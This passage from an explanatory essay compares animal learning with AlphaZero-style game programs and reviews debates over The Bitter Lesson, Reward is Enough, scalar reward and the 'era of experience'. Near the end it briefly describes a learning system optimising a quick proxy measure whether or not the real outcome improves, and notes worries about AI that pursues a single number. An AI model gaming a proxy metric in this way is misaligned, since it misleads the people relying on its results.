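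Daw and colleagues designed a task to separate the two influences in people. The person first chooses A or B, which leads to one of two second stages, X or Y, where they choose again and may win money. A usually leads to X and B to Y, but about three times in ten each leads to the other stage. Suppose a person chooses A, ends up at Y and wins. By the law of effect, the person should be more likely to choose A again, since a reward followed it. Someone who understands the task will switch to B, because the reward came at Y and B leads there more often.

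People's choices showed both model-based and model-free influences. So did a signal in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain that researchers had associated with purely model-free learning. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* reports a similar mix in the choices of seven rats. They ran a total of 26,481 laps of a two-stage maze whose feeders had different delays.

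Daw and Dayan (2014), in *The algorithmic anatomy of model-based evaluation*, call it "largely a truism" that humans and other animals build and use models of their surroundings. They add that planning with a model takes a lot of computation, which gives an animal a good reason to rely on stored values much of the time. AlphaZero makes a similar compromise by searching a little and using learned estimates for the rest.

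These results are evidence that stored values of Lind's kind don't explain everything animals do. They don't refute associative learning in a wider sense, because a rat could predict an outcome by following a chain of associations from the lever to the food to the illness. They also don't show that Mulcahy and Call's apes were planning. An animal capable of planning may still act from habit, especially after a lot of practice at the tested behaviour.

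### People and AlphaZero at four-in-a-row

Chess takes people years to learn and is hard to model, so researchers have also compared how people and machines learn a smaller game. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They built a model of how people choose moves and checked it against their choices, response times and eye movements. The model combines a rough evaluation of positions with a search, and its results indicate that people look further ahead as they gain expertise.

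Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on the same game and measured their progress in similar terms. Like the people, the programs came to evaluate positions better and to look further ahead. Looking further ahead contributed most to their playing strength, though less so late in training. The programs also became stronger as their policies concentrated on fewer moves. This is probably connected to the deeper search, because a fixed number of simulations can look further ahead when spread over fewer moves.

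This similarity is real but rather general. Almost any player that improves by combining judgement with search would show it, however it worked internally. *Pattern Recognition and Selective Search* makes an equally general comparison for chess, where AlphaZero and human experts both rely mainly on recognising patterns and searching selectively. AlphaZero still searched far more positions than any grandmaster could.

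In *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, Lin et al. (2024) later reported a clearer difference. A program that was strong at four-in-a-row failed 93% of the puzzles they set it. Its learned strategies lacked some features that people use, and adding an evaluation function based on human play improved its accuracy on the puzzles by 15%. The result resembles the gap that Zhou and Riis described between a champion and an expert. It comes from a short workshop paper on one program, and longer training or more search might have changed it.

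### From a possible mechanism to the actual one

Lind's simulations show that a mechanism could produce a behaviour. Showing that it does so in a particular animal requires further evidence, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as they do in the counter game.

It is a mistake to treat a possible explanation of behaviour as the actual one, whether the explanation is simple or sophisticated, as the case of the crow Betty shows. In 2002 researchers at Oxford gave her a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the hook, Betty bent the straight wire into a new one. She had almost no experience of such material, and the researchers suggested that she might have understood what hooks do. But as Halina recounts, Betty sometimes made a hook and then used the other end of the wire. Later studies of New Caledonian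 crows, Betty's species, indicated that shaping hooked tools like this is part of their natural behaviour. Inherited behaviour and insight had both been possible explanations from the start, but that did not establish which, if either, explained what Betty did.

Psychologists have traditionally preferred the simpler explanation in such cases, at least since C. Lloyd Morgan in the 1890s. Lind adds the practical argument that a formal learning model makes definite predictions and can fail, whereas "the raven thought ahead" is hard to turn into a simulation. This is a good reason to test the associative model first. But a model that can be written in two lines is not necessarily the one evolution produced, and to work at all it may depend heavily on perception and inherited tendencies that it doesn't describe.

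Better evidence would come from cases where the candidate explanations predict different behavior. Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they can't learn the right answer during the test. After training, an experimenter could also change how much the animal wants the food, as in the lever experiment, or offer an unfamiliar tool that would work equally well. Patterns of error, such as an animal using the wrong end of its own hook, also reveal things that successes would hide.

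AlphaZero is even further from settling how people think. It shows that one combination of learning and search can reach superhuman play at chess. People reach a lower standard but from far fewer games, and a theory of human learning also has to explain how they learn from so few.

### The Bitter Lesson

The most influential defence of the thesis that simple learning suffices is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Its argument is stronger than an analogy between ravens and chess programs. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that when researchers built their own knowledge into programs, it helped at first and was satisfying, but general methods that could use ever more computation always overtook these programs in the end. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and vision as examples, and named search and learning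 as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. He thought the contents of a mind were far too complicated to write in by hand, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

AlphaZero fits this history very well, and so do KataGo's Go-specific inputs, which sped up learning but weren't necessary. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, people designed convolutional networks because they knew an object remains the same object when it moves across an image. Brooks also objected to how much data and computation the general methods require.

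Another weakness of Sutton's essay as a claim about minds is that it concerns what works best for engineers who can count on computers getting cheaper. An animal has one brain and one lifetime and may die of a mistake, so inborn knowledge can be very valuable to it even if it only saves time. Sutton could be entirely right about AI even if animals are born with a lot of the kind of structure he advises engineers to leave out. He also doesn't claim that a learning rule is enough by itself, since he counts search among the general methods.

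### Reward is enough, and the trouble with a single number

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, went further in *Reward is Enough*, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel trying to get as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried them, allow for the seasons and cope with rival squirrels. A sufficiently rich environment makes all these abilities useful for getting food, so nobody needs to specify a separate goal for vision or memory. They also conjectured that a good enough reinforcement learner in such an environment would acquire these abilities in practice.

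The conjecture is difficult to test because a failure can always be blamed on a poor learner or an environment that was too simple. Evidence from self-play is consistent with part of it. Hide-and-seek agents learned to use ramps and boxes without any reward for touching them. But they learned only what the game demanded, and had no advantage when they later had to build a shelter for a different purpose. KataGo, which was rewarded for winning, never learned to judge circular groups properly because its training opponents seldom punished the mistake. How far reward is enough therefore depends heavily on the environment, which people designed in these cases.

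*Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputes another assumption, arguing that a single number, or scalar, can't account for creatures with several conflicting needs. Suppose an animal can spend the day in a place with 10 units of food and no water, a place with 10 units of water and no food, or a place with 4 of each. It may survive only in the third place, but if its reward is a weighted sum of food and water, one of the other two always scores higher. With weights of one half, those two each score 5 and the third scores 4. If the weights are unequal but still add up to 1, the better of those two scores more than 5 and the third still scores 4.

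A defender can choose a different formula, such as the smaller of the two amounts, which gives the balanced place 4 and the others 0. This works for a fixed trade-off, but the reward for a drink then depends on how much the animal has already eaten, so the animal has to keep track of that. Needs also change during the day. An animal that has stored one combined value for each place must relearn those values when it becomes thirsty, while one that has stored separate values for food and water can reweigh them immediately. Lind's model has the same limitation, as it has no motivational states and can't yet account for birds that store food they don't currently want.

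Vamplew and colleagues accept the use of reward but want several rewards, kept separate. They also consider it dangerous to build a powerful AI system that pursues a single number. Their argument leaves the main idea of *Reward is Enough* largely intact, but it shows that the simplest version omits the problem of balancing competing needs, such as hunger and thirst, which animals face every day.

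### The Era of Experience

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* turned the thesis into a research programme. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, they want AI to move from training on human knowledge to learning from its own experience. Such a system would use a world model to predict the consequences of its actions, and would keep learning for months or years instead of being trained once. Silver considers large language models limited because they are built on what people already know.

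He left DeepMind to pursue this at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Its recruits include Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on the spinning-top account of games, and Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the machine-discovered learning rules. Investors take the idea seriously, but their funding is not evidence that it is true.

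The main objection is that few problems outside games and mathematics allow quick practice and automatic scoring, and even AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton present as an early sign of the new era, started from human code and mathematics. In education, for example, a result may take years and can depend on much besides the system's actions. If designers substitute a quicker measure, the system learns to improve that measure, whether or not the result improves. A learned world model could provide faster practice, but errors in MuZero's learned model made long searches harmful in new mazes.

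Sutton has his own doubts about simulators. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents the plans of Oak Lab, which he founded with Javed, a former student. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations of it will always need updating. Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. On this point he is closer to animal psychology than most of his field is. A network that stops learning after training, as KataGo's did, is an odd model for an animal, which learns throughout its life. But the hypothesis weakens the support that AlphaZero gives to Sutton's wider view, since AlphaZero's world was small enough to simulate perfectly.

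### Buckner's middle position

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has defended a more moderate form of the thesis, notably in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He argues that the debate has misrepresented empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. Philosophers such as John Locke and David Hume denied that people are born with knowledge about particular subjects, but they assumed that a newborn mind has general faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention. Buckner thinks that deep learning supports this kind of empiricism, and that AI will progress by adding and connecting such faculties.

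In terms of Marcus's formula, Buckner accepts innate algorithms and rejects most innate knowledge. MuZero roughly fits his description. Its network handles perception, its search resembles imagination, and nearly all its knowledge of a particular game comes from playing it. Buckner's position also fits the animal evidence, since a rat could be born able to build models and still have to learn what each lever does.

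Critics can reply that "general" is a matter of degree. A tree search that alternates between two players is general across board games but useless for smelling food. Several items on Marcus's list, such as representing objects, places and causes, are at least as general as a memory. The two men therefore disagree less than it first appears, and much of their disagreement is about whether a newborn already expects objects to persist and causes to have effects, or learns this within months using broader faculties. Games can't answer that question, so researchers would have to control what newborn animals see and test whether a network with only general faculties learns the same things from the same experience.
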